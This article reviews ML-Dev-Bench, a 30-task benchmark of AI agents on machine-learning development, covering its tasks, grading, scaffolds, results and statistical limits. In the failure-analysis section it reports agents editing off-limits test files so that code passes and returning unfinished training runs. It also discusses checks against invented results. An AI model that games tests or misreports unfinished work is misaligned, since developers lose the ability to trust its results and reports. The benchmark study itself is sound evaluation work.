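# ML-Dev-Bench: testing AI agents on machine-learning development work

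## What is ML-Dev-Bench, and how does it test an agent?

ML-Dev-Bench is a benchmark that tests AI agents on a fixed set of 30 tasks, with a fixed way of grading them. The tasks come from the everyday work of building machine-learning models and range from downloading a dataset to improving a model that already works. Harshith Padigela, Chintan Shah and Dinkar Juyal released the benchmark in February 2025 with the preprint *ML-Dev-Bench*, which at first described 25 tasks. Padigela and colleagues brought the 30-task version to a workshop on AI agents at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

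An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Because a language model on its own only produces text, it needs software, called a scaffold, to give it the instruction, run the commands it writes and return the output. Scaffolds differ in the tools they offer and in how they determine the next step, so the same model may pass a task in one scaffold and fail it in another. Testing an agent therefore means testing the scaffold and model together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). Every score on ML-Dev-Bench is for one such pair, here called a system, such as the coding scaffold OpenHands with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

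### The work and the gap

To develop a model, a developer first collects or downloads examples, converts them to a common format and sets some aside for testing. In a training run, a program goes through the other examples repeatedly and adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. A run can take minutes or weeks, so the program periodically saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint, which the developer can test, share or train further. Developers spend much of their working day debugging, which means finding out why a run crashed or why the model learned nothing. They record the settings and results of each run in an experiment log so that they can compare runs.

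General coding benchmarks cover little of this. The best known, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request along with the project's code, and has to write a change that makes the relevant tests pass without breaking the others. This is real programming, but model developers also face faults that raise no error and fail no test. For example, a training script can run to the end and produce a classifier that does no better than guessing.

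The other established kind of test is modeled on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants get a prepared dataset and a scoring rule, and they compete to make the best predictions. Padigela and colleagues place two earlier agent benchmarks, MLE-bench and MLAgentBench, in this group. They object that such competitions require little of a developer's usual work: building on other people's code and models, connecting third-party tools, tracking down faults that span several components, and balancing performance against cost.

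Padigela and colleagues state this gap without measuring it, and it is less clear-cut than they suggest. Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared several such benchmarks in *MLOps-Bench* and credited both ML-Dev-Bench and MLAgentBench with tasks grounded in code repositories. Of the two benchmarks that Padigela and colleagues criticise, only MLE-bench lacked such tasks in that comparison.

### The six categories

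Padigela and colleagues sort the tasks as follows.

| Category | Tasks | What the agent works on |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset handling | 3 | Downloading noisy Imagenette; downloading a dataset that does not exist; preprocessing a dataset |
| Model training | 6 | Downloading a pretrained model (one task for each of two libraries); fine-tuning an image classifier; overfitting a small dataset; large training logs; training on CIFAR-10 |
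| Debugging | 7 | Shape mismatches (two tasks); losses that turn into "not a number"; normalisation for a pretrained model; faults in a model and its data loader; the evaluation of a small language model; a vision transformer |
| Model implementation | 7 | ChannelViT (three levels); Multi-head Latent Attention (two versions); the image generator VAR; Proximal Policy Optimization |
| API integration | 1 | Logging with Weights & Biases |
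| Model performance | 6 | Improving results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a long-tailed CIFAR-10, noisy Imagenette, image segmentation and BoolQ |

One dataset handling task asks for a dataset that does not exist. This seems to test honesty, since a good agent would presumably report that it found nothing rather than substitute another dataset or invent files. "Overfit on small dataset", under model training, is a standard check in which a developer trains a model on a handful of examples until it has memorised them. A model that cannot do this probably has a fault.

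The debugging task on losses concerns a common failure, in which the loss becomes "not a number". This can happen when the adjustments to the weights grow from step to step until the numbers exceed what the computer can represent. The script may keep running for hours without producing anything useful. The agent has to find the cause, and Padigela and colleagues describe debugging as work across long training logs, metrics and several code files at once.

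In model implementation, the agent writes a component from a description. One example is Proximal Policy Optimization, a method for training a model by reward that developers of language models have used to shape their models' answers. API integration (an API is the interface through which one program uses another) has a single task, in which the agent connects a training script to Weights & Biases, an online service that stores experiment logs. One task is little to base a category on, especially since third-party tools were part of the paper's case for a new benchmark.

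Unlike most of the others, the performance tasks are open-ended. In one, the agent receives a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, along with its saved checkpoint, and has to improve on this baseline. The agent has no list of steps to follow, so it must try ideas, train, compare results and try again.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, class all of ML-Dev-Bench's tasks as "handcrafted ML workflows". Padigela and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, rather than filtering them from some 90,000 changes that programmers had made, as Jimenez and colleagues did. Writing the tasks made it possible to isolate one fault or vary one condition at a time, but it also means that the mix reflects three people's judgement of what model development consists of. In their comparison, Tran and colleagues found nothing in ML-Dev-Bench on serving (making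 a finished model answer requests from users) and only partial coverage of monitoring and end-to-end projects.

### One task from start to finish

In one simple task, the agent downloads noisy Imagenette. Imagenette is a small collection of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, including churches, golf balls and chain saws. It comes with a table of labels, some of them deliberately wrong, which researchers use to study how well a model learns from bad data. The table has one row for each photograph and separate columns for error rates of 1, 5, 25 and 50 per cent. One photograph of a cassette player has the label "chain saw" in the 50 per cent column and its true label in all the others.

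The agent begins with a written instruction and a working directory, where it must save its results. It has to download the collection, search it for the file with the labels, load only the labels from the 50 per cent column, and produce summary statistics for the classes.

This contains a trap, whether intended or not. The photographs sit in folders named after their true class, and a lot of standard image-loading code takes labels from folder names. An agent that uses this code sees no error message and produces tidy statistics for the wrong labels. To avoid that, it has to read the instruction closely and look at the downloaded data before writing code.

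Padigela and colleagues do not show the check for this task, but a program can count the photographs in each class and compare the totals with the correct numbers, which follow from the table. It does not need the agent's own account of its success. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

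### The ChannelViT ladder

ML-Dev-Bench has three versions of one implementation task, which differ in how much help the agent gets. The task is to implement ChannelViT, an architecture that Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos (2023) designed in *Channel Vision Transformers* for images with more than the usual red, green and blue channels. In that paper's experiments, the microscope images have eight channels and the satellite images have 18.

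An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch, with all its channels together, into one token, the unit that a transformer processes. ChannelViT produces a separate token for every channel of every patch. The token for patch $n$ in channel $c$ is

$$\mathrm{pos}_n + \mathrm{chn}_c + W\,x[c, p_n]$$

Here $x[c, p_n]$ is the pixel values of that patch in that channel, and $W$ is a table of learned weights that turns them into a vector of the right length. The learned vector $\mathrm{pos}_n$ marks the patch's position, and $\mathrm{chn}_c$ marks the channel. All channels share $W$ and the position vectors, but each has its own channel vector. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 of them. If the image has eight channels, ChannelViT turns it into 1,568 tokens, while the ordinary design produces 196.

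The formula fits on a line, but the code has to keep patches and channels apart throughout, and a programmer who attaches the channel vectors in the wrong order gets a model that still runs. Tests are the natural protection against such a slip. The three levels take the protection away bit by bit:

- At Level 1 the agent receives a complete specification, examples and tests.
- At Level 2 it receives the specification and the tests, without the examples.
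- At Level 3 it receives only the specification. The tests and examples stay hidden.

When the tests are visible, an agent can write the code, run the tests, read what failed, and change the code. At Level 3, without visible tests, it has to judge for itself when the code is right, perhaps by writing its own tests. The architecture is the same at every level, so an agent that passes Level 2 but fails Level 3 plausibly relied on the test feedback to pass. This is uncertain because each level is a single task, which an agent can fail by bad luck.

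### Running and grading

Padigela and colleagues wrote a software framework called Calipers to run the benchmark. It consists of evaluation tasks, agents and metrics. Each task has a written description, starting files (code and data) and validation code that decides whether the agent passed. The agent gets the description and a working directory containing the starting files. It works and saves its results in that directory, and then the validation code inspects them. Calipers can also record how many steps the agent took, how many tokens of text the model processed and what that cost. They installed the common machine-learning libraries beforehand so that agents don't have to set up the machine. They also kept the components separate so that other people can add a task or agent without rewriting the rest.

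The ML-Dev-Bench paper lists four kinds of validation check, which vary in strength. The validation program can run tests on the agent's code, which catch only the errors they cover. It can also check that the agent produced the required files. This is a weak check on quality, since a file may contain nonsense, and it can also be unfair. Anthropic describes this problem in connection with Terminal-Bench, another benchmark for agents. If the instructions don't say where to put a file but the test checks a specific location, a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own.

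When the agent has to deliver a trained model, the program can load the saved checkpoint and measure its performance. This check is the hardest to fool with false claims, because an agent gains nothing by reporting an accuracy that its model does not reach. The last kind of check queries Weights & Biases for the metrics and files that the agent should have logged. It confirms that the right entries reached the log, but not that a sound training run produced them.

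The result for each task is pass or fail, and the score of a system is its success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks passed}}{\text{tasks set}} \times 100\%$$

Each of the 30 tasks is worth about 3.3 percentage points, whether it takes one download or a long series of experiments, so a category's weight depends on how many tasks it contains. Debugging and model implementation together make up 14 tasks, almost half the score. A system that failed every performance task could still reach 80%.

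ML-Dev-Bench gives no partial credit, so its success rate cannot separate an agent that got nine tenths of the way from one that never started. Partial credit can make a large difference. On Tran and colleagues' own benchmark, the best system solved 31.2% of the tasks but passed 68.7% of the individual tests. Strict counting is reasonable for a developer who wants finished work. It is less suited to measuring how far an agent has to go, particularly in long tasks, where one mistake near the end fails the whole task.

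Padigela and colleagues also leave out some details that a reader needs to judge how hard the tasks are. They do not state the pass marks for the performance tasks, so a reader can't tell whether an agent had to raise a baseline's accuracy by one point or by ten, though the released validation code must contain some threshold. They don't specify the hardware or a time limit either. They cap two of the agents at 50 steps, but a step can be a command that lists the files in a folder or one that waits for a training run, whose length depends on the machine.

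## Which agents were compared, and how did they do?

Padigela and colleagues built their five systems from three scaffolds (ReAct, OpenHands and AIDE) and three language models. ReAct and OpenHands are closely related, while AIDE works on a different principle.

### The three scaffolds

ReAct is the simplest. The idea comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who had a language model write down a thought before it acted and then showed it the result of the action. At step $t$ an ordinary agent has a context of past observations and actions, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to

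$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

where $L$ is everything the model could write in words. An action from $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and produces no observation, but it joins the context, so the model can make a plan and refer back to it later. On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, a model with thoughts answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for the same model with actions alone. Yao and colleagues also noticed a typical fault, in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

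Padigela and colleagues wrote a plain ReAct agent as a baseline, with no prompts beyond the task. It has a tool for running short commands and tools for creating, listing and editing files. It also has a tool that starts a long command in the background and another that waits for a while and then checks on it. Without these two, an hour-long training run would either block the agent's loop or go unwatched.

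OpenHands is a much larger open-source project, which Wang, Li and colleagues described in *OpenHands* (2024). Its default agent works in a sandbox, an isolated operating system, with a command line, a Python session and a web browser. The scaffold keeps a chronological record of every action and result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. At each step the agent either runs code or writes a message to the user, for example to ask for clarification. Wang and colleagues added few specialised tools because they reasoned that a model can already write most of what it needs in Python. The tools they did add include helpers for editing particular lines of a file.

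*Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), a paper on a competing agent, describes the default OpenHands agent as a single ReAct loop with a more open set of actions. Comparing ReAct with OpenHands therefore mostly means comparing their tools and engineering.

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, treats machine-learning work as a search. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, define the goal as finding the best program

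$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

where $S$ is the space of possible programs and $h$ gives each one a score, such as its accuracy on held-out examples. AIDE first asks the model for several drafts, each a brief plan followed by a single-file Python program. It runs every draft and stores the program and its score in a tree. When a program crashes, AIDE gives the model the error log and asks for a repair, up to a fixed number of attempts. Otherwise it usually takes the best working program so far and asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score comes from that change. At the end it returns the program with the highest score.

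AIDE uses a fixed rule to decide whether to draft, repair or improve a solution, while in ReAct and OpenHands the model decides. AIDE also gives the model a summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history, so the prompt stays short however long the search lasts.

AIDE's approach suits Kaggle competitions, where every entry has a score, and on MLE-bench it did better than OpenHands with the same model. Many ML-Dev-Bench tasks have no score to improve, such as those that pass or fail on whether a dataset is on the disk in the right form. AIDE outputs a program and a metric and treats all other files as by-products, so Padigela and colleagues had to fetch those files from its working directory before they could check them.

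### The five systems

Padigela and colleagues ran ReAct with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and AIDE with GPT-4o only. The 50-step limit applied to ReAct and OpenHands. They state no such limit for AIDE, whose steps would be hard to compare anyway because one step can mean writing and running a whole program.

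OpenHands and Sonnet were an obvious pair because *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) had reported in November 2024 that together they solved 53% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench problems. For AIDE, Padigela and colleagues settled for GPT-4o because they considered OpenAI's reasoning model o1 too expensive.

*ML-Dev-Bench* lists the Claude model as "Claude Sonnet 3.5 10-2022", but Anthropic had not released any Claude model by October 2022. This is evidently the version of 22 October 2024, whose identifier in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* ends in 20241022. The version matters because Anthropic sold two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October version solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified and the earlier one 33.4%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Anthropic retired both in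 October 2025.

### The results

OpenHands with Sonnet passed 15 of the 30 tasks, ReAct with Sonnet passed 14, and the other three systems passed five each. None of the five passed any of the performance tasks. The table breaks down the results of the four systems that Padigela and colleagues tested initially. It doesn't include OpenHands with Gemini, which they added later.

| Category | OpenHands, Sonnet | ReAct, Sonnet | AIDE, GPT-4o | ReAct, GPT-4o |
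|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset handling | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Model training | 5/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Debugging | 4/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Model implementation | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| API integration | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Model performance | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 | 0/6 |
| All tasks | 15/30 (50%) | 14/30 (47%) | 5/30 (17%) | 5/30 (17%) |

The choice of model made a large difference to the results, while the choice of scaffold made almost none. ReAct passed 14 tasks with Sonnet and 5 with GPT-4o, and OpenHands passed 15 with Sonnet and 5 with Gemini. OpenHands therefore passed only one more task than ReAct when both used Sonnet, and ReAct and AIDE passed the same number with GPT-4o. The one-task gap is weak evidence of a difference between scaffolds, because ReAct passed that task, a training task, with GPT-4o, so its tools were almost certainly sufficient.

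This is suggestive, but the benchmark has results for only five of the nine possible combinations of its three scaffolds and three models. We can't tell from these results how AIDE would have done with Sonnet.

AIDE and ReAct on GPT-4o tied, but they did not pass all the same tasks. They had three passes in common: downloading a pretrained model from the Torchvision library, overfitting a small dataset, and repairing a shape mismatch, which occurs when one part of a network passes the next an array of the wrong size. Only AIDE repaired the other shape mismatch. That fits its design, because a shape mismatch normally stops the program with an error message, and AIDE has a repair step for such failures. Only ReAct connected the training script to Weights & Biases.

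AIDE's only success in dataset handling was on the task involving a dataset that does not exist. Depending on the check, an agent might pass this task by trying to download something and ending up with nothing, so the result is not clear evidence of honesty.

A poor fit between AIDE and the tasks can explain only part of its low score. AIDE failed all six performance tasks, where an agent has to raise a model's score, even though these are close to what Jiang and colleagues built it for. The weaker model, GPT-4o, probably accounts for some of this, since it passed no performance or implementation task in either scaffold.

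### Fifteen tasks that no system passed

OpenHands with Sonnet passed every task that any of the five systems passed. No system passed the other 15, so taking the best attempt at each task would still give a score of 50%.

OpenHands passed the three dataset tasks, the Weights & Biases task, every training task except CIFAR-10, four debugging tasks and the two easier versions of ChannelViT. No system trained the CIFAR-10 classifier as required. None solved the remaining three debugging tasks or the other five implementation tasks, which include ChannelViT without visible tests, both versions of Multi-head Latent Attention (a memory-saving design for language models) and Proximal Policy Optimization.

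Padigela and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well defined the tasks were. Agents did well when the instructions were clear and worse as tasks became more open-ended and complex. In the notes published with the code, they add that agents failed at debugging and implementation tasks that required changes to large existing codebases.

The debugging tasks show what "well defined" might mean in practice. The titles of the solved tasks name the symptom or the faulty part: two shape mismatches, losses that become "not a number", and the wrong normalisation for a pretrained model. One unsolved task is called only "Fix problems in model and dataloader". The agent presumably has to find out how many faults there are as well as repair them, and the dataloader, which feeds in the data, can be wrong without causing a crash.

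Still, no single property is common to all 15 failures. Training on CIFAR-10 is a routine exercise with a clear goal, and seems to have been difficult mainly because it takes a long time. Proximal Policy Optimization is a published, precisely defined algorithm. One version of Multi-head Latent Attention left the tests visible, and no system passed that either. The failed tasks differ in their combinations of length, vagueness, missing feedback and codebase size, and there are too few tasks to separate the effects of each.

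An agent may also have improved its model on the performance tasks and still scored zero because it missed the unstated pass mark.

### How the agents failed

Some failures had little to do with machine learning. ReAct with Sonnet tended to stop and ask for feedback, particularly during implementation and training tasks, despite instructions to continue to the end. This would be a minor problem if someone were there to answer, but the test was unattended. A simple loop of this kind also typically ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, so asking a question can end the run.

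On long training tasks, ReAct with Sonnet also returned before the run had finished, even though it had a tool for this situation. Padigela and colleagues found OpenHands more persistent. Returning early is a more serious weakness than asking questions, because an agent that hands over an unfinished model has either misjudged the state of its work or not checked it.

ReAct with Sonnet correctly set up noisy Imagenette, a photograph collection with deliberately wrong labels, when that was the whole task, but got the same step wrong when it was part of a longer training task. This suggests that success on short tasks may not predict performance on long projects. However, this is only one example, and the agent might also have failed the short task on another attempt.

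In other runs, agents broke explicit instructions. Padigela and colleagues report that ReAct with GPT-4o left out required files and introduced indentation errors into code it was supposed to repair. They also observed agents editing test files that were off limits. Such an edit can be an innocent attempt to make the code run, but it makes the test worthless, since an agent can pass any test by changing what it checks.

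### What the effort looked like

Padigela and colleagues recorded the tokens and cost of each task for the two Sonnet systems. They have no such figures for AIDE, which doesn't use the software library that did the counting. These are some of the more telling rows:

| Task | Both systems | ReAct tokens | ReAct cost | OpenHands tokens | OpenHands cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset preprocessing | passed | 27,210 | $0.08 | 42,277 | $0.10 |
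| ChannelViT, Level 1 | passed | 352,141 | $1.09 | 267,508 | $0.32 |
| ChannelViT, Level 2 | passed | 338,055 | $1.06 | 177,182 | $0.22 |
| ChannelViT, Level 3 | failed | 33,208 | $0.09 | 53,475 | $0.12 |
| Multi-head Latent Attention | failed | 1,022,125 | $3.16 | 1,706,146 | $1.91 |
| The same, tests hidden | failed | 40,068 | $0.16 | 380,506 | $1.28 |
| Improving a CIFAR-100 model | failed | 30,493 | $0.12 | 1,133,630 | $3.53 |

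OpenHands used more tokens than ReAct on the Multi-head Latent Attention task but cost less, because it makes efficient use of prompt caching, a discount for text that the model has recently processed.

Running all 30 tasks cost about $10 with ReAct and $17 with OpenHands. OpenHands spent $15 of its total on tasks it failed, and every OpenHands run that cost more than 32 cents failed. These sums are approximate because the figures for two of the tasks OpenHands failed are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

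On the performance tasks, ReAct and OpenHands failed in different ways. In four of the six, ReAct used between 29,000 and 40,000 tokens, little more than it needed to preprocess a dataset, so it seems to have barely attempted the experiments these tasks call for. OpenHands used 10 to 37 times as many tokens on the same four tasks and also failed, although the 50-step limit may have cut some of these runs short.

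ChannelViT gives the clearest hint about the effect of feedback. When the tests were removed at Level 3, ReAct's token use fell to a tenth and OpenHands' to less than a third. This suggests that failing tests kept the agents working, and that without them the agents stopped once they had written something plausible. Token use also fell on Multi-head Latent Attention, from about a million to 40,000 for ReAct, but there the extra work with visible tests did not lead to a pass.

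The size of the drop exaggerates the difference in work. A ReAct loop sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each step adds $k$ tokens to that history, a run of $n$ steps processes roughly

$$k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, so a run with ten times the tokens may have had only about three times the steps.

The token counts also don't prove that the missing tests caused the failures. With so few runs, some of the drop may be due to chance. An agent may also have written its own tests at Level 3, passed them and reasonably stopped, leaving an error that only the hidden tests would catch. Its problem would then be incomplete testing rather than no testing. Padigela and colleagues have published their run logs, which readers could check for such tests.

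## How far can the scores be trusted, and do they describe today's agents?

The first version of ML-Dev-Bench had 25 tasks. OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 15 of them, for a top score of 60%. Padigela and colleagues then added five tasks: debugging a vision transformer, Proximal Policy Optimization, two versions of Multi-head Latent Attention, and improving a CIFAR-100 model. No system passed any of the five, so the top score fell to 50%, even though the agent still passed the same 15 tasks and was no worse than before. Five new tasks as easy as downloading a pretrained model would have raised its score to 67%.

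The scores also depend on how the tasks are weighted. Weighting the six categories equally, instead of the individual tasks, would raise OpenHands with Sonnet from 50% to 62%. It would also break the tie between the two GPT-4o systems, putting ReAct at 27% and AIDE at 16%, only because ReAct passed the single API integration task. Neither weighting is better justified, because neither is based on measurements of how developers spend their time.

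Scores on other agent benchmarks depend just as heavily on the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an experiment with three models, each in three scaffolds, on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The rest came from chance and from particular combinations of the three. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares systems across many benchmarks, attributes 75% of the variance in scores to differences between the benchmarks. A score of 50% on ML-Dev-Bench therefore can't be compared with 50% on another test, but comparisons between systems on the same 30 tasks are more reliable.

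### Thirty tasks, one result each

The results table gives one outcome per task for each system, and Padigela and colleagues leave the variation between runs to later work. The error bars below are not in their paper, but they follow from its table. If the 30 tasks were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a system that passed a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks would have a 95% Wilson interval of

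$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 15 passes out of 30, true success rates from 33% to 67% fit the result reasonably well. For five passes out of 30, the range is 7% to 34%. For zero out of six, the result on the performance tasks, it is 0% to 39%. One system might have scored zero on those tasks through bad luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why all five did.

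The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a margin of error of zero for a result like zero out of six. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using such error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, because they are usually far too narrow. Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow here, since it assumes that tasks are independent. ML-Dev-Bench has three versions of ChannelViT, two downloads of pretrained models and two shape mismatches, and an agent that can do one task in a group is more likely to succeed at the others.

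Scores also vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each system ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the variation persisted even at the setting that should make a model's output repeatable. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and led to different solutions. One system solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. With a second or third attempt, a system might therefore have passed some of the 15 ML-Dev-Bench tasks that none passed.

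Scores should vary more from run to run on a smaller benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 6 points on 30 tasks if results on each task are equally variable. That is nearly two tasks, so OpenHands' one-task lead over ReAct could easily be due to chance.

### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The intervals for 15 passes and five passes just overlap, but comparing them ignores that every system attempted the same tasks. A more sensitive test compares two systems task by task, leaving out the tasks that both passed or both failed and counting how many of the rest each passed. If the two systems were equally good, each remaining task would be equally likely to be passed by either one. With ten such tasks, the probability that the same system passed them all would be $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 0.2%.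 The table applies this calculation to the published results.

| Held fixed | Comparison | Tasks only the first passed | Tasks only the second passed | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Sonnet and Gemini | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| ReAct | Sonnet and GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 1.2% |
| Sonnet | OpenHands and ReAct | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE and ReAct | 2 | 2 | 100% |

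Changing the model changed the outcome on 10 or 11 tasks, depending on the scaffold, nearly always in Sonnet's favour. Changing the scaffold changed the outcome on one or four tasks, depending on the model, with no clear winner. Related tasks do not account for Sonnet's lead. In ReAct, Sonnet beat GPT-4o on both of the easier ChannelViT levels, but counting these as one win still leaves Sonnet ahead by nine tasks to one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

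The model mattered more than the scaffold in this experiment, but the experiment hardly tested scaffolds. ReAct and OpenHands are closely related, and AIDE ran only with GPT-4o, which failed most tasks in either scaffold, so the choice of scaffold could make little difference.

Later evidence on how much the scaffold matters is mixed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that scores varied 5.2 times as much across models as across scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the scaffold mostly affected token use, and the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software engineering and 34% in a general-purpose one. These findings may be compatible. A scaffold that lacks a necessary tool can sharply lower a good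 model's score, but when the scaffolds all suit the work, the choice of model probably matters more.

### Slips in the paper and a missing yardstick

The ML-Dev-Bench paper gives the result on the performance tasks as 0/5 in the text and 0/6 in the table. The 0/5 looks like a leftover from the 25-task version, since one of the five tasks added later, CIFAR-100, is a performance task. The cost table also lists the same OpenHands figures, $0.288 and 253,445 tokens, for both CIFAR-10 training and the noisy Imagenette performance task, so at least one row is almost certainly wrong. Neither error changes whether an agent passed or failed a task.

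A more serious gap is that Padigela and colleagues report no human attempts. A developer working under the same conditions might pass all 30 tasks or only 20, so a reader can't tell how a score of 50% compares with human performance. Without human attempts, a reader also can't tell whether a task that every agent failed is hard or has a faulty instruction or check.

Faulty checks are common. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, cite an audit of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, which found that about one in six failed runs should have passed. Checks also pass solutions that should fail. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the typical leading agent.

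### Are the performance tasks too narrow?

Zou and colleagues compare ML-Dev-Bench with their own benchmark, FML-bench, and object that only ML-Dev-Bench's performance tasks test whether an agent can improve a baseline. They call these tasks relatively simple because they cover narrow problems, such as classification and segmentation, and begin from fixed starter files. In FML-bench, the agent works in established research repositories and has to find a better method for each of eight problems, including fairness and learning from few examples. In the privacy task, for example, it must make it harder for an attacker to find out which images a classifier was trained on, while keeping the classifier accurate.

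Five systems passed none of the tasks in the category described as "relatively simple", so the objection is more convincing as a point about the range of abilities tested than about difficulty. A developer can raise the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with well-known recipes, so a pass would not show that an agent can devise a new method. But ML-Dev-Bench tests development work, where competent use of known recipes is valuable. Zou and colleagues also praise its low coding barrier, because a good idea is less likely to fail through a programming mistake when the agent starts from working code.

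Their measurements of the research process would have been useful here. For example, the step completion rate, which is the share of the allotted experiments that an agent carries out, would have quantified the difference in persistence between ReAct and OpenHands on ML-Dev-Bench's performance tasks.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

Dong and colleagues argue that many agent benchmarks stop separating the best models because they reduce each run to a pass or a fail. They re-scored published runs from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The contest scores divide the top ten models into three groups that can be told apart. When they counted only whether a run reached the level of the median human contestant, the ten models could no longer be told apart, although nearly half the runs had beaten that human. Requiring runs to match the contest winner separated some of the newer models,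 but it gave 89% of the older ones zero on every task.

ML-Dev-Bench's performance tasks resemble that second case. The bar was too high for all five systems, so the results cannot show which came closest. For measures of the kind that Kaggle uses, such as accuracy, Dong and colleagues propose a graded score between two fixed points:

$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{J - J_{\text{base}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}}}\right)\right)$$

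Here $J$ is the agent's result, $J_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is a strong reference result. Invalid runs score zero. If the baseline classifier were 80% accurate and the reference 90%, an agent that reached 84% would score 0.4.

Dong and colleagues report that the remedy has limits. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 measure a quantity that a grader could use in this way. Regrading MLE-bench did not help, because its pass marks still separated the leading models. In ML-Dev-Bench, the method would suit the performance tasks and perhaps a few training tasks, but not a dataset download.

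For tasks with several tests, a benchmark could report the share that passed. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, runs scored as failures still passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average, with stronger models towards the upper end.

Partial credit can also make bad work look good. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in working machine-learning projects and asked agents to repair them. With ten bugs in each project, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the score of the project's model to 92% of its original level on average, but it fixed every bug in only 14% of the projects. A developer who trusted the restored score would have left the remaining bugs in place. ML-Dev-Bench's strict scoring is therefore defensible for debugging and implementation tasks, and the performance tasks most need a graded score.

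The benchmark's small size also has an advantage, because almost any research group could afford to run it repeatedly. A full run with OpenHands cost about $17, so ten runs would have cost around $170. This makes the lack of repeats in the original paper harder to excuse.

### What newer agents can do

ML-Dev-Bench appears to have no published results for newer models, so its scores describe the agents of early 2025. Two benchmarks from late 2026 test some of the same skills, but their tasks and grading differ, so their percentages are not an update of ML-Dev-Bench's.

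Tran and colleagues released MLOps-Bench in October 2026. It has 212 tasks from 31 public repositories, and they used 187 for the evaluation. The tasks cover data pipelines, training, serving, monitoring and other parts of running a model in production. A language model wrote each task from evidence in the repository, along with a correct solution and a plausible but flawed one. Tran and colleagues kept a task only if the correct solution passed its tests and the flawed one failed. Every task therefore has at least one solution that passes, which the ML-Dev-Bench paper does not establish for its unsolved tasks.

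The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 31.2% of the tasks, with a 95% interval of 25% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code solved 19.4%. These were not the latest models, since Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September. The main problem was code that did the wrong thing in 57% of Codex's failures and syntax errors in only 3%.

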